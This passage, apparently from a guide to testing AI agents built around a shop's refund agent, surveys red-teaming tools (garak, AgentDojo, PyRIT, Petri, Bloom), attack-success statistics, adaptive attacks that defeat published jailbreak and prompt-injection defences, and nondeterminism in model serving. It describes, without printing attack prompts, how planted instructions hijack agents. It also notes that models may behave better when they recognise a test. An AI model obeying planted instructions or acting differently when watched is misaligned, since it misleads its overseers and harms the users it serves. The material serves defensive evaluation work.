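Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. It says the final scores barely changed because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The compiler bug also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The low rate of misrouting helps to explain the delay. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a suite of 500 single-request cases sends about four there, and even if all four failed, the pass rate would drop by less than one percentage point. A suite that runs on separate test servers would send no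 requests to the wrong server.

Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The company fixed the routing and reversed the other two changes. It then added a test for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

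### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next complaints were about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product around the model.

| Introduced | Change | Why testing didn't stop it | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | The default reasoning effort went from high to medium, to shorten waiting times | Tests showed slightly lower quality, and the company accepted the trade-off | 7 April |
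| 26 March | The harness was meant to delete old reasoning once after an idle hour, but deleted it on every later turn | The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it | 10 April |
| 16 April | A new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words | Several weeks of testing had shown no regression | 20 April |

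The tests did detect a small loss from the change in reasoning effort. The company misjudged how much users would mind that loss, and reversed the change after users complained.

The deletion bug got through human and automated code reviews, tests of single components, tests of the whole product and use by the company's own staff. Users saw the agent repeat itself and forget what it had been doing. Finding the cause took more than a week. The shop could have a similar fault if its harness trimmed old messages when a customer came back after a break. It can test for this by moving the harness's clock forward two hours in the middle of a conversation, continuing for several turns, and checking that the agent's replies still reflect the refund it has already paid.

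The word limits caused the problem in combination with other prompt changes. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations than before. One of these evaluations, which had not been part of the checks before release, showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. It will give changes that might reduce quality a longer trial period and release them gradually. More of its staff will also use the public build of Claude Code instead of the version for testing new features.

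## Automated adversarial probe suites

Some customers will try to talk a shop's AI agent into paying them money they are not owed, and will change their approach when it refuses. An adversarial suite imitates these customers with stored or generated inputs, called adversarial probes, and measures how often the probes succeed.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the system to do something its developer has forbidden, such as paying $400. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads while working for another person. If the shop's agent reads product reviews, a stranger could affect another customer's refund by planting an instruction in a review.

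### The parts of a probe suite

Most probe suites have the same five parts. garak, an open-source scanner for language models, keeps them separate (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, *garak*, 2024).

| Part | Name in garak | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of probes | Probe | False claims of authority, each with a request that the agent should transfer |
| Optional variation | Buff | The same messages reworded, or translated into another language and back |
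| Target | Generator | The agent, with a test copy of the database |
| Detector | Detector | Code that looks for a payment the rules forbid |
| Report | Report | The share of forbidden payments that the probes obtained |

The detector is a grader that looks for failures, so a "hit" counts against the system. Some of garak's detectors search for telltale words, and others use trained classifiers. One checks whether a software package the model recommended exists in a public package index, because an attacker could publish a malicious package under a name the model invented. Its result for the same reply can change once someone publishes a package with that name, so a team needs a saved copy of the index to reproduce the result.

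garak logs every prompt, reply and detector result, and keeps a separate log of the hits. Its report puts the most successful probes first and can group them by several published lists of vulnerabilities. The grouping affects the headline results, so a comparison between two reports needs the same one.

### Fixed collections of probes

Many of garak's probes are stored prompts, and one run can send thousands of them. The probes include prompt injection, text in unusual encodings, requests for malware and attempts to make the model repeat its training data. HarmBench, published in 2024, is a fixed collection of harmful requests with a classifier to judge the answers. It became a common benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, and newer studies still use it.

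A probe is useful only if the rules forbid what it asks for. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten prompts on political activities from an earlier study, which had treated any answer that complied with the prompt as a breach of OpenAI's usage policy. It finds that answering would clearly break the policy for one prompt, would clearly be allowed for two, and was borderline for the other seven. The shop would make the same mistake if it included a rude demand for $80 on day ten among its probes, because the agent should pay that.

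Fixed collections also become less useful over time. Their prompts can end up in the training data of new models, as Anthropic warns, and developers can tune a system against a public list without making it safer in general. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, an article from the security consultancy NVISO, describes a chatbot whose one rule was never to reveal its instructions. The team had tested it with known jailbreaks, but two days after launch a user got the instructions with a simple variation that the suite didn't contain. NVISO doesn't name the team, so nobody can check the story, but it illustrates how a system can pass tests of old attacks and still be easy to break.

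### Instructions planted in a simulated environment

AgentDojo tests prompt injection by giving an agent a legitimate task and hiding a malicious one in the data it will read. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo's four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging app Slack. The malicious text sits where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. After the run, code checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, for example by looking for a money transfer.

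The suite also gives the agent each malicious task directly, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent can't complete the task even then, its failure to complete it under attack doesn't show that it is secure.

*AgentDojo* (2024) began with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, and later versions have more than 900 combinations of a user task with a malicious one. The US AI Safety Institute at NIST built an extended version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, for its research into agent hijacking. A successor, *AgentDyn* (2026), requires agents to revise their plans as they learn more about the environment. It has three settings: shopping, the code-hosting site GitHub and daily life. *AutoDojo* (2026) counts 60 user tasks, 28 malicious tasks and 560 combinations in *AgentDyn*.

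*AutoDojo* also cites AgentDyn's results for CaMeL, a defence that needs detailed policies for each setting. No attack succeeded on any model tested, but the agents completed no user tasks. Adversarial suites therefore have to report how many legitimate tasks the agent completes as well as how many attacks succeed.

### Models that write and adapt the probes

In the third design, a second model writes the probes, reading the target's reply to each one before writing the next. PyRIT, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, supports both this kind of multi-turn attack and stored prompts. Its components for altering prompts and scoring replies are interchangeable. garak also has a module in which one model converses with another to provoke a failure.

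Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to look for unexpected misbehaviour. The tester supplies short scenario descriptions, called seed instructions. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the tools, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the transcript.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 seed instructions. Two auditor models each ran all of them on every target, which gave 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored each transcript. Anthropic cautions that a score depends on the largely arbitrary number of scenarios that could bring out the behaviour, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

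Version 2.0 also made the scenarios more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better. As a side effect, opportunities for misconduct came later and among more routine material, and some models missed them. A transcript with no misconduct may therefore mean only that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

Version 3.0 of Petri came out in May 2026, according to the news report *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026). Anthropic says testers can now modify the auditor and the target separately. According to its developer, Meridian Labs, an add-on called Dish tests a model inside the harness it runs in after release, with the real instructions and tools. Anthropic also handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool's results would be independent of any AI company.

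Bloom, which is now integrated with Petri, measures how often a chosen behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model reads the tester's description of the behaviour and any example transcripts, and works out what to look for.
2. It writes detailed scenarios that might bring out the behaviour.
3. A model plays the user and the tools in each scenario, until the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
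4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model summarises the whole suite.

The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. The shop could describe the behaviour as "pays a refund that the rules forbid after the customer applies pressure" and have Bloom generate the customers. However, checking the refund records would be more reliable than using the judge's score.

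Bloom generates new scenarios on each run, even with the same configuration. Gupta and colleagues produced three suites of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, and the rate at which the behaviour appeared mostly varied little between suites. Single scenarios were less stable. When they ran each scenario five times, scores were steady for those that nearly always or nearly never brought out the behaviour, but could differ between runs for those in between.

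The model that plays the user matters more. In one check, Gupta and colleagues instructed the target to become increasingly peppy and compared it with an ordinary version of the same model. The two differed by about one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six when the other models did. A low rate from Bloom can therefore mean that the model playing the user failed to draw out the behavior, and Gupta and colleagues recommend publishing the full configuration with every result. For single-turn tests, Bloom can also use the same prompts each time.

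### Attack success rate and the number of attempts

The usual result of an adversarial suite is the attack success rate. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, this is normally the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that succeed. A goal might be to obtain a $400 refund for an order from 45 days ago. A suite may make several attempts at each goal and count it as reached if any one of them works. In that case, the rate depends on how many attempts the suite allows.

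If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attack attempt has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Both figures describe the same agent, so an attack success rate is meaningless without the number of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this flaw in a published comparison that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. For each harmful request, the new method could pick the most promising of 392 responses, while the older one got a single response. Even a 1% chance of success per response would produce at least one success in 392 about 98% of the time, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

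They then tested how well repetition works without any special method. They sent each plain harmful request 50 times to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, at a temperature of 2, and got at least one compliant reply for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a new attack method should have to beat simple repetition before anyone credits it with finding a weakness.

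Large numbers of attempts also explain some alarming headlines. Dziemian (2026) reports a prompt injection competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. With about 21,000 attempts per model, even a model that failed only 1 in 10,000 attempts would have about an 88% chance of failing at least once. The result shows that none of the models was immune, but comparing them requires the attack success rate per attempt for each model.

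### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard. If goals differ in difficulty, the average chance of success per attempt is not enough to predict the effect of repeated attempts. In each column of this table, the average chance is 1%.

| Attempts per goal | Every goal has a 1% chance | Chances spread evenly from 0% to 2% | One goal in ten has a 10% chance, the rest none |
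|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 57% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 10% |

The middle column uses a result from *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). If the goals' chances of being reached on a single attempt are spread evenly from 0 to b, the share still unreached after k attempts is (1 − (1 − b)ᵏ⁺¹) / (b(k + 1)). In the last column, more attempts soon stop helping because nine out of ten goals are impossible for the attack to reach.

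Measured success rates are similarly uneven. The US AI Safety Institute raised the average success rate of its attacks on agents from 57% to 80% by repeating them, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, two independent attempts would have been enough to reach 82%, so some attacks probably worked almost every time and others almost never.

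Differences between goals can also reverse the ranking of attack methods as the number of attempts grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran two attack methods against GPT-4.1 mini on HarmBench. The method that did worse with one attempt per goal did better with 15, so a team that tested each goal only once would have misjudged which method was more effective when attackers can retry.

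Feng and colleagues also estimate the risk from many attempts without making them all. They count the successes in a smaller number of attempts, n, at each request and fit a curve to how the chances vary between requests. The success rate for a larger number, N, is then approximately

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n / N)^α

where ASR is the attack success rate and α comes from the fitted curve. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero, so the rate rises slowly. If an attack reaches 60% of its goals in 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts about 84% for 1,000 attempts. In their tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. The fitted α applies only to the requests, attack, target and judge that produced it, so the shop would have to estimate its own.

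Both formulas also assume that the attempts are independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment that broke this assumption by sending one fixed prompt per goal 100 times to a model at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The replies could differ only through small effects of how the server batched requests, so the 100 attempts were close to one attempt repeated. As a check, *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. A value near 1 means that the attempts at least produced different text.

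Adaptive attempts are also dependent, because each one builds on what the attacker learned from the last, but their success rate can rise faster than the formula predicts. A deployed system can also limit the number of attempts. If the shop blocks a customer after three refused demands, the success rate for 100 attempts applies to an attacker with many accounts.

### Defences that pass fixed probes and fail adaptive ones

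The strongest evidence against relying on fixed probes is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the reported attack success rates were near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

| Type of defence | Rate on fixed probes | Rate under adaptive attack |
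|---|---|---|
| Two that add reminders or markers to the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| One that trains the model on known attacks | 2% | 96% |

Separate filters that scan for malicious text did little better. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four more than 90% of the time, and past the most resistant one 71% of the time. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. On a subset of the scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded in every one. Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that the successful attacks had not merely fooled the detector.

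These are worst-case results, because Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power and chose the attack they thought most likely to defeat each defence. The rates therefore do not predict how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues describe surviving an automated attack as "necessary but not sufficient" for robustness, since someone may later find a better attack.

Other studies have found smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. With adaptive attacks, the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B, both small open models.

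*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces rules on an agent's tool calls from outside the model. An adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, succeeding in 2.6% of cases compared with 4.2%. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten one, so a stronger one might still get through. But the result makes sense, because persuading a model doesn't change rules enforced outside it. The shop's refund tool works in the same way if its code rejects every amount above $100.

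With Progent, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in the Slack setting and from 56.3% to 28.5% in the workspace setting, and runs needed about 15 times as many model calls. In the workspace setting, the standard attack never worked even without Progent, so those tests could measure only Progent's drawbacks.

### What fixed suites are still good for

Nasr and colleagues' results undermine claims that a defence is secure because it stopped a list of old attacks, but the list is still useful. If a stored probe gets $400 out of the refund agent, the shop has found a real fault, whatever other attacks might also work. A fixed suite can find such faults with little effort after every change, and because the probes stay the same, the shop can compare the new and old versions case by case.

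Adaptive testing takes much more computation than fixed testing. In *SecPO* (2026), a study of training models to resist prompt injection, the fixed attack covered all the tasks in AgentDojo's four settings. The adaptive attack covered 80 combinations of tasks, fewer than a tenth of those available, and none from the banking setting. Each adaptive attempt required a complete run of the agent, often with several model turns and tool calls. If the shop spent its whole testing budget on adaptive attacks against the refund limit, it might never test the 30-day rule.

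The results are also harder to compare. Suppose an adaptive prober breaks the old agent on 12 of 50 goals and the new one on 7. The new agent may be safer, or the prober may have chosen worse attacks the second time. To find out which, the shop can run the prober several times on each version with the same budget, and test the new agent with the attacks that broke the old one.

The shop should then add the successful attacks to its fixed suite. Single messages are easy to store and resend, but conversations are harder to replay because the new agent may reply differently, so that the next stored message no longer makes sense. For conversations, the shop can store the goal and general approach and have a model write new messages for each test. It should also test a few variations of each stored attack, since a developer can block one wording without fixing the weakness.

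NIST argues that security evaluations have to keep changing because attackers adapt to particular targets and defences. It sees competitions between human attackers as one way to keep up. The shop could reasonably run the fixed suite after every change, and use adaptive probers and a few inventive people before a major release or after any change to the agent's defences.

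## Why the same prompt can produce different outputs

If the shop sends its agent the same message about the same order twice, the agent may pay a refund the first time and transfer the customer the second time. Sometimes the model received different text in the two runs, for example because a tool returned different data. But a model can also reply differently to the same text, either because the software draws tokens at random or because the arithmetic that produces the tokens' scores comes out slightly differently. A fixed seed or a temperature of zero removes the randomness but leaves the differences in arithmetic.

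### Random draws and seeds

Computers usually generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe how most modern serving software uses these numbers to pick a token. It multiplies a random amount gᵢ by the temperature T, adds the result to the token's score zᵢ, and picks the token with the highest total:

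total for token i = zᵢ + T × gᵢ

In the toy vocabulary from earlier, "refunded" has a score of 2, "issued" has 1 and "sent" has 0. If the temperature is 1 and the seed gives random amounts of 0.3, 1.5 and −0.2, the totals are 2.3, 2.5 and −0.2, so the software picks "issued". It picks the same word every time it starts from that seed. At a temperature of zero, the random amounts have no effect, and it picks "refunded".

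Both methods repeat their choice only if the scores are the same each time. "Issued" leads by 0.2 here, so a tiny change in the scores would not change the choice, but it might if the lead were 0.001. Karvonen and colleagues recomputed models' replies with the original seed and found that over 98% of the tokens matched, though even rare mismatches add up over a long reply.

### Rounding and the order of addition

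The scores change because computers round numbers to fit the format they are stored in. Most fractions are stored as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits and an exponent that gives the size. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) illustrates this with a format that holds three digits. Adding 1,230 and 23.4 should give 1,253.4, but the format stores 1,250.

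How much gets lost depends on the order of the additions. The programming language Python gives these two results, where 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Python's floating-point numbers hold about 16 significant digits, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 leaves it unchanged, and subtracting 1e20 then gives zero. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results. The correct sum was zero, and every result was within 10⁻¹⁶ of it.

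A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single score, and it usually stores numbers with far fewer digits than Python does. Changing the order of those additions can change the score.

### From server load to a different reply

A server that runs a language model processes many users' requests together in a batch, because this is much more efficient than handling them one by one. The batch is how other people's requests affect the shop's results:

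1. The number of requests arriving at that moment determines the size of the batch.
2. The size of the batch determines the order of the additions. In a large batch, each of the processor's cores can work out whole sums by itself. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and then combines the results.
3. The different order changes some of the scores slightly.
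4. If two tokens are almost tied, the change can put the other one first.
5. The model computes every later token from the text so far, so the rest of the reply can differ as well.

The three-digit format shows the effect of the second step. Suppose the terms are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. One core working from left to right gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. The same happens when it adds each remaining 4, so the total is 1,000. If two cores take two terms each, the first gets 1,000 after rounding and the second gets 8, and their combined total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

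Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different replies. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and the other eight with "New York City".

Once two replies differ, they rarely match again for long. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again on a server receiving six requests per second. The first few hundred tokens usually matched, and some replies matched for all 512 tokens. But after the first mismatch, most replies differed again almost immediately. A short message from the refund agent will therefore often come out the same, but when an agent reasons at length before it acts, rounding has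 more chances to change its decision.

Most of these differences affect only the wording. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of load, from eight requests at a time to all of them at once.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed with load | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
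| Accuracy at the three loads | 93.7% to 94.0% | 94.6% to 94.9% |

The overall accuracy hardly moved, but a regression test compares individual cases. A team that ran its suite once when the server was quiet and again when it was busy could see several verdicts change and wrongly blame its latest edit. Tool calls can change too. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 188 requests that required a function call, and in two of them the model wrote a different call when the shape of the batch changed.

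Batch size can affect a model's output even if two sizes give the same result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a 2026 paper on checking model outputs, found groups of batch sizes that gave identical results in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. These groups became rarer as the text got longer.

### Parallel timing is rarely the cause

A common explanation is the timing of parallel work. The cores of a graphics processor (GPU) can finish in a different order each time. If the software uses atomic adds, which add each core's result to a shared total as soon as it arrives, the order of addition changes from run to run.

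Thinking Machines Lab argues that this explanation is wrong for ordinary language models, because the software that computes their replies doesn't normally use atomic adds. The article includes a short program that multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and checks that the result is identical every time. The cores work in parallel, but the software combines their results in a fixed order. A server that received the same set of requests would therefore return the same replies. However, the set of requests changes, and a single user can neither see nor control it.

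There are exceptions. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) found atomic adds in software for LoRA, which adapts a model by adding a small set of weights. These adds changed the output in 17.3% of comparisons on maths problems and 15.0% on programming problems. Adding the parts in a fixed order removed this variation and increased latency by only 1.69%, though changing the batch size could still alter the output.

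Qi and colleagues found another exception when they repeated one prompt on an Nvidia H100 GPU with no other requests in the batch. Qwen3-8B gave different replies until they switched off the cuDNN attention library. In one case the replies diverged at the 280th step, where a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 and a competing token overtook it. That drop is the smallest possible change for a number of that size in the 16-bit format they used. They did not establish whether timing inside the library was responsible. A team that runs its own server should therefore repeat one request on an otherwise idle machine before concluding that batching caused the differences.

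### Experts, caches and hardware

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many parts, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. As Karvonen and colleagues explain, some of these models limit how many tokens an expert can take from one batch. If other customers' tokens fill an expert, the shop's token has to go to another expert or skip that step. This can change the scores by much more than a rounding error, and fixing the order of addition would not prevent it. Not every mixture-of-experts model has this problem. Xin and colleagues made the output of one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, independent of the rest of the batch.

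Some servers compress numbers to eight bits using a single scale for the whole batch, so one customer's data can affect how the server rounds another's.

Most servers save their results for text they have already processed and reuse them when the same text comes up again. This reuse can also change how the software groups the additions. The first run of a test case may process the whole prompt, and the second may reuse saved results for most of it, so the two outputs can differ even on an idle server.

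Changing the type of GPU, or the number of GPUs the model is split across, can change the order of addition. In the regression study by Kübler and colleagues, changing the GPUs flipped about twice as many scores as rerunning the same command. Software versions can also matter. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found differences between versions 11.8 and 12.0 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, but none between versions 12.8 and 12.9 on the A100.

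### Making the order independent of the batch

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. It is batch-invariant if it gives a request the same result whatever other requests are in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels for the three operations in its test model that add up many numbers. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies to the Feynman prompt were identical.

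The hardest of the three is attention, the operation that lets the model use earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Suppose it has to combine 1,000 stored entries. If four cores are free, ordinary software might give each of them 250 entries. The batch-invariant kernel always uses parts of 256, here three full parts and one of 232, so the number of free cores can affect the speed but not the result.

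The fixed order slows generation. On one GPU, Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short replies with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds once that version had a better attention kernel. Thinking Machines Lab attributes much of the slowdown to software not yet optimised.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode built on this work for SGLang, another open-source serving program. Gond and colleagues found that this mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than the standard mode with Llama 3.1 8B on H100 GPUs. All requests in a batch have to use the slower kernels even if only one of them needs a repeatable result. In one test with 11 requests, a single such request reduced throughput from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

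*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes faster batch-invariant kernels that the Chinese company DeepSeek designed for its own model. For attention, it uses one kernel that keeps each text on a single group of cores and another that spreads a text over several groups to avoid leaving cores idle. Both add the numbers in the same order, so they give identical results. DeepSeek calls the overhead "negligible" but gives no figure for it. For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced Nvidia's standard library, and it claims to match or beat the usual method in most major scenarios.

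Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but results still vary because the serving software chooses kernels and their settings based on the batch. Their system, Detent, analyses how this choice is made, finds the few values that carry information about the batch, and fixes them before the server starts. It had to fix nine values for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Detent then tests different settings to find fast ones for the expected traffic.

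With Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100s, Detent's typical latency per token was 8% to 11% above the standard. If the traffic changes, the fixed settings may no longer suit it. In the worst case, Qwen3-30B-A3B took more than four times as long on long documents with settings chosen for short chats as with settings chosen for those documents.

### Keeping the standard kernels

The simplest way to keep other requests from affecting an output is to process each request alone. Qi and colleagues tried a version that handles prompts one at a time and pads the later steps to a fixed size. It took 3.2 to 3.4 times as long as ordinary batching.

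Their own system, BlockLock, still processes requests in batches but keeps the batch shape constant. In the main version, each request occupies a row of a set width, padded with blanks, and the number of rows never changes. The standard kernels then perform the same additions for a request whatever the other rows contain. When the same request was run twice alongside different requests, the two outputs always matched with BlockLock, compared with only 53% of the time with ordinary batching.

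BlockLock increased running time by 0.5% to 0.8% in PyTorch, a general machine-learning library, and by 5.4% to 6.9% in vLLM. These figures are averages for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in batches of four with short replies. The blanks can add more time when the prompts vary widely in length, and one group of four realistic requests took 43.5% longer. Qi and colleagues tested no mixture-of-experts models, and their guarantee does not extend to a different batch size or type of GPU.

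LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues published in January 2026, lets the server work normally and corrects the result:

1. The server generates a run of tokens, for example 64, in the usual way alongside other requests.
2. It recomputes those tokens in a single pass. This pass always has the same size, so its order of addition never changes.
3. If the two versions agree, the server releases the tokens to the user.
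4. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that point, discards the rest and continues from there.

The server also replaces its stored intermediate results with the recomputed ones. Otherwise, small differences could remain in them and affect later tokens.

This is practical because checking many tokens at once is much faster than generating them one by one, and because mismatches are rare. In the worst of eight workloads, the server had to regenerate 11% of the tokens. Users can request the check for individual prompts. When one request in 11 was checked, the server produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 without any checks. The advantage can disappear if every request is checked. With every request checked on a set of chat conversations, LLM-42 was 6% slower than SGLang's deterministic mode, which works out to about 40% below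 normal throughput.

Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and compared it with their own system, Detent. When every request was checked, LLM-42's typical response time was four to five times Detent's. LLM-42 did slightly better than Detent on long documents when at most 20% of requests needed checking. Although the researchers were comparing a rival's system with their own, they ran tests to check that their copy of LLM-42 was about as fast as the original. One of these tests failed at first, and they changed its criterion after seeing the data.

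The overheads below are measured in different ways, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Each method's developers reported its figures, except for SGLang's mode.

| Method | Reported cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | 1.6 to 2.1 times the running time | Qwen3-8B, one GPU |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 24% to 36% lower throughput | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 |
| LLM-42, 2% of requests checked | 3% higher typical response time | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 |
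| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | "Negligible" for attention, no figure | DeepSeek-V4 |
| BlockLock, main version | 0.5% to 6.9% more running time | Qwen3-8B and 14B, batches of four |
| Detent | 8% to 11% higher latency per token | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s |

Speed matters less for a test suite than for a service with customers waiting. If the shop ran an open model on its own server, it could use a deterministic mode for its tests and accept that they take twice as long. It would also need a temperature of zero or a fixed seed. With a fixed seed, replies can still vary if the server doesn't keep each request's random numbers separate. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode gave repeatable seeded replies when every request in the batch used the same sampling method, but the replies changed in all 20 tests where another request used a different method.

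### What users of hosted models can control

A company that uses a model through a provider's API can resend the same text and specify a model version, but it can't choose the batch, the kernels or the GPU. With models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, it can't set the temperature to zero either.

Some APIs have offered a seed setting. Gond and colleagues cite a 2023 guide to the then-new one in OpenAI's API. A team should check whether its model still accepts a seed. Even if it does, replies may still differ, because in managed services a seed usually can't remove the variation that comes from the provider's servers (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). A provider could offer batch-invariant serving, but Gond and colleagues wrote that people mostly used deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

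If the model's weights are public, a customer can at least check whether a provider's replies differ only by rounding. Karvonen and colleagues recompute each reply on a trusted copy of the model, adding up how far each of the provider's tokens scored below the copy's own choice. Near-ties add almost nothing to the total compared with large gaps. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original.

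A team testing a closed model has no copy of it to compare with and cannot switch off the variation in the model's outputs, so the team has to run each test case several times.

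## Freezing, recording and replaying a test run

Repeated runs of a test case measure how much a model's output varies, but only if everything else stays the same. If the shop edits its refund policy between the fifth run and the sixth, the later runs test a different system. Similarly, a second team trying to reproduce the result must first find out exactly what the original team ran.

### What can change besides the model's arithmetic

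Each of these changes could alter the result of the kettle test, where the agent should pay a $40 refund on day ten, even though nobody has edited the test case.

| Part | What might change | How to fix or record it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider moves a general model name to a newer version | Request an exact version, and record it and the provider |
| Prompt | Someone adds a sentence to the agent's instructions | Store the full text alongside the code |
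| Harness | An update drops old messages sooner | Record the version of the code |
| Tools | The order lookup starts writing 3 April as 04/03 | Run a saved version of each tool |
| Data | An earlier run has already refunded the kettle | Restore a saved database before every run |
| Clock | The kettle gets a day older every day | Set the test's clock to a fixed date |
| Network | A web page that the agent reads changes | Block access, or return saved pages |
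| Grader | The shop edits the rubric or updates the grading model | Record the grader's version, prompt and settings |

Testers can easily forget to control the clock. Suppose the test database gives 1 March as the purchase date. On 11 March the agent should pay, but from 1 April, which is day 31, an agent that follows the rules will refuse to pay and fail the test. The tester can set the clock to 11 March for every run, or have the test runner calculate a purchase date ten days before the current one. If the clock is fixed, every part of the system has to use the same date. If the database uses 11 March but the harness puts the real date in the model's prompt, the model may treat the kettle as months old.

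Network access can also let a model search for a benchmark's answers. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) describes network access as one of the most consequential settings in NIST's draft guidelines on automated testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to disable internet access unless the test needs it.

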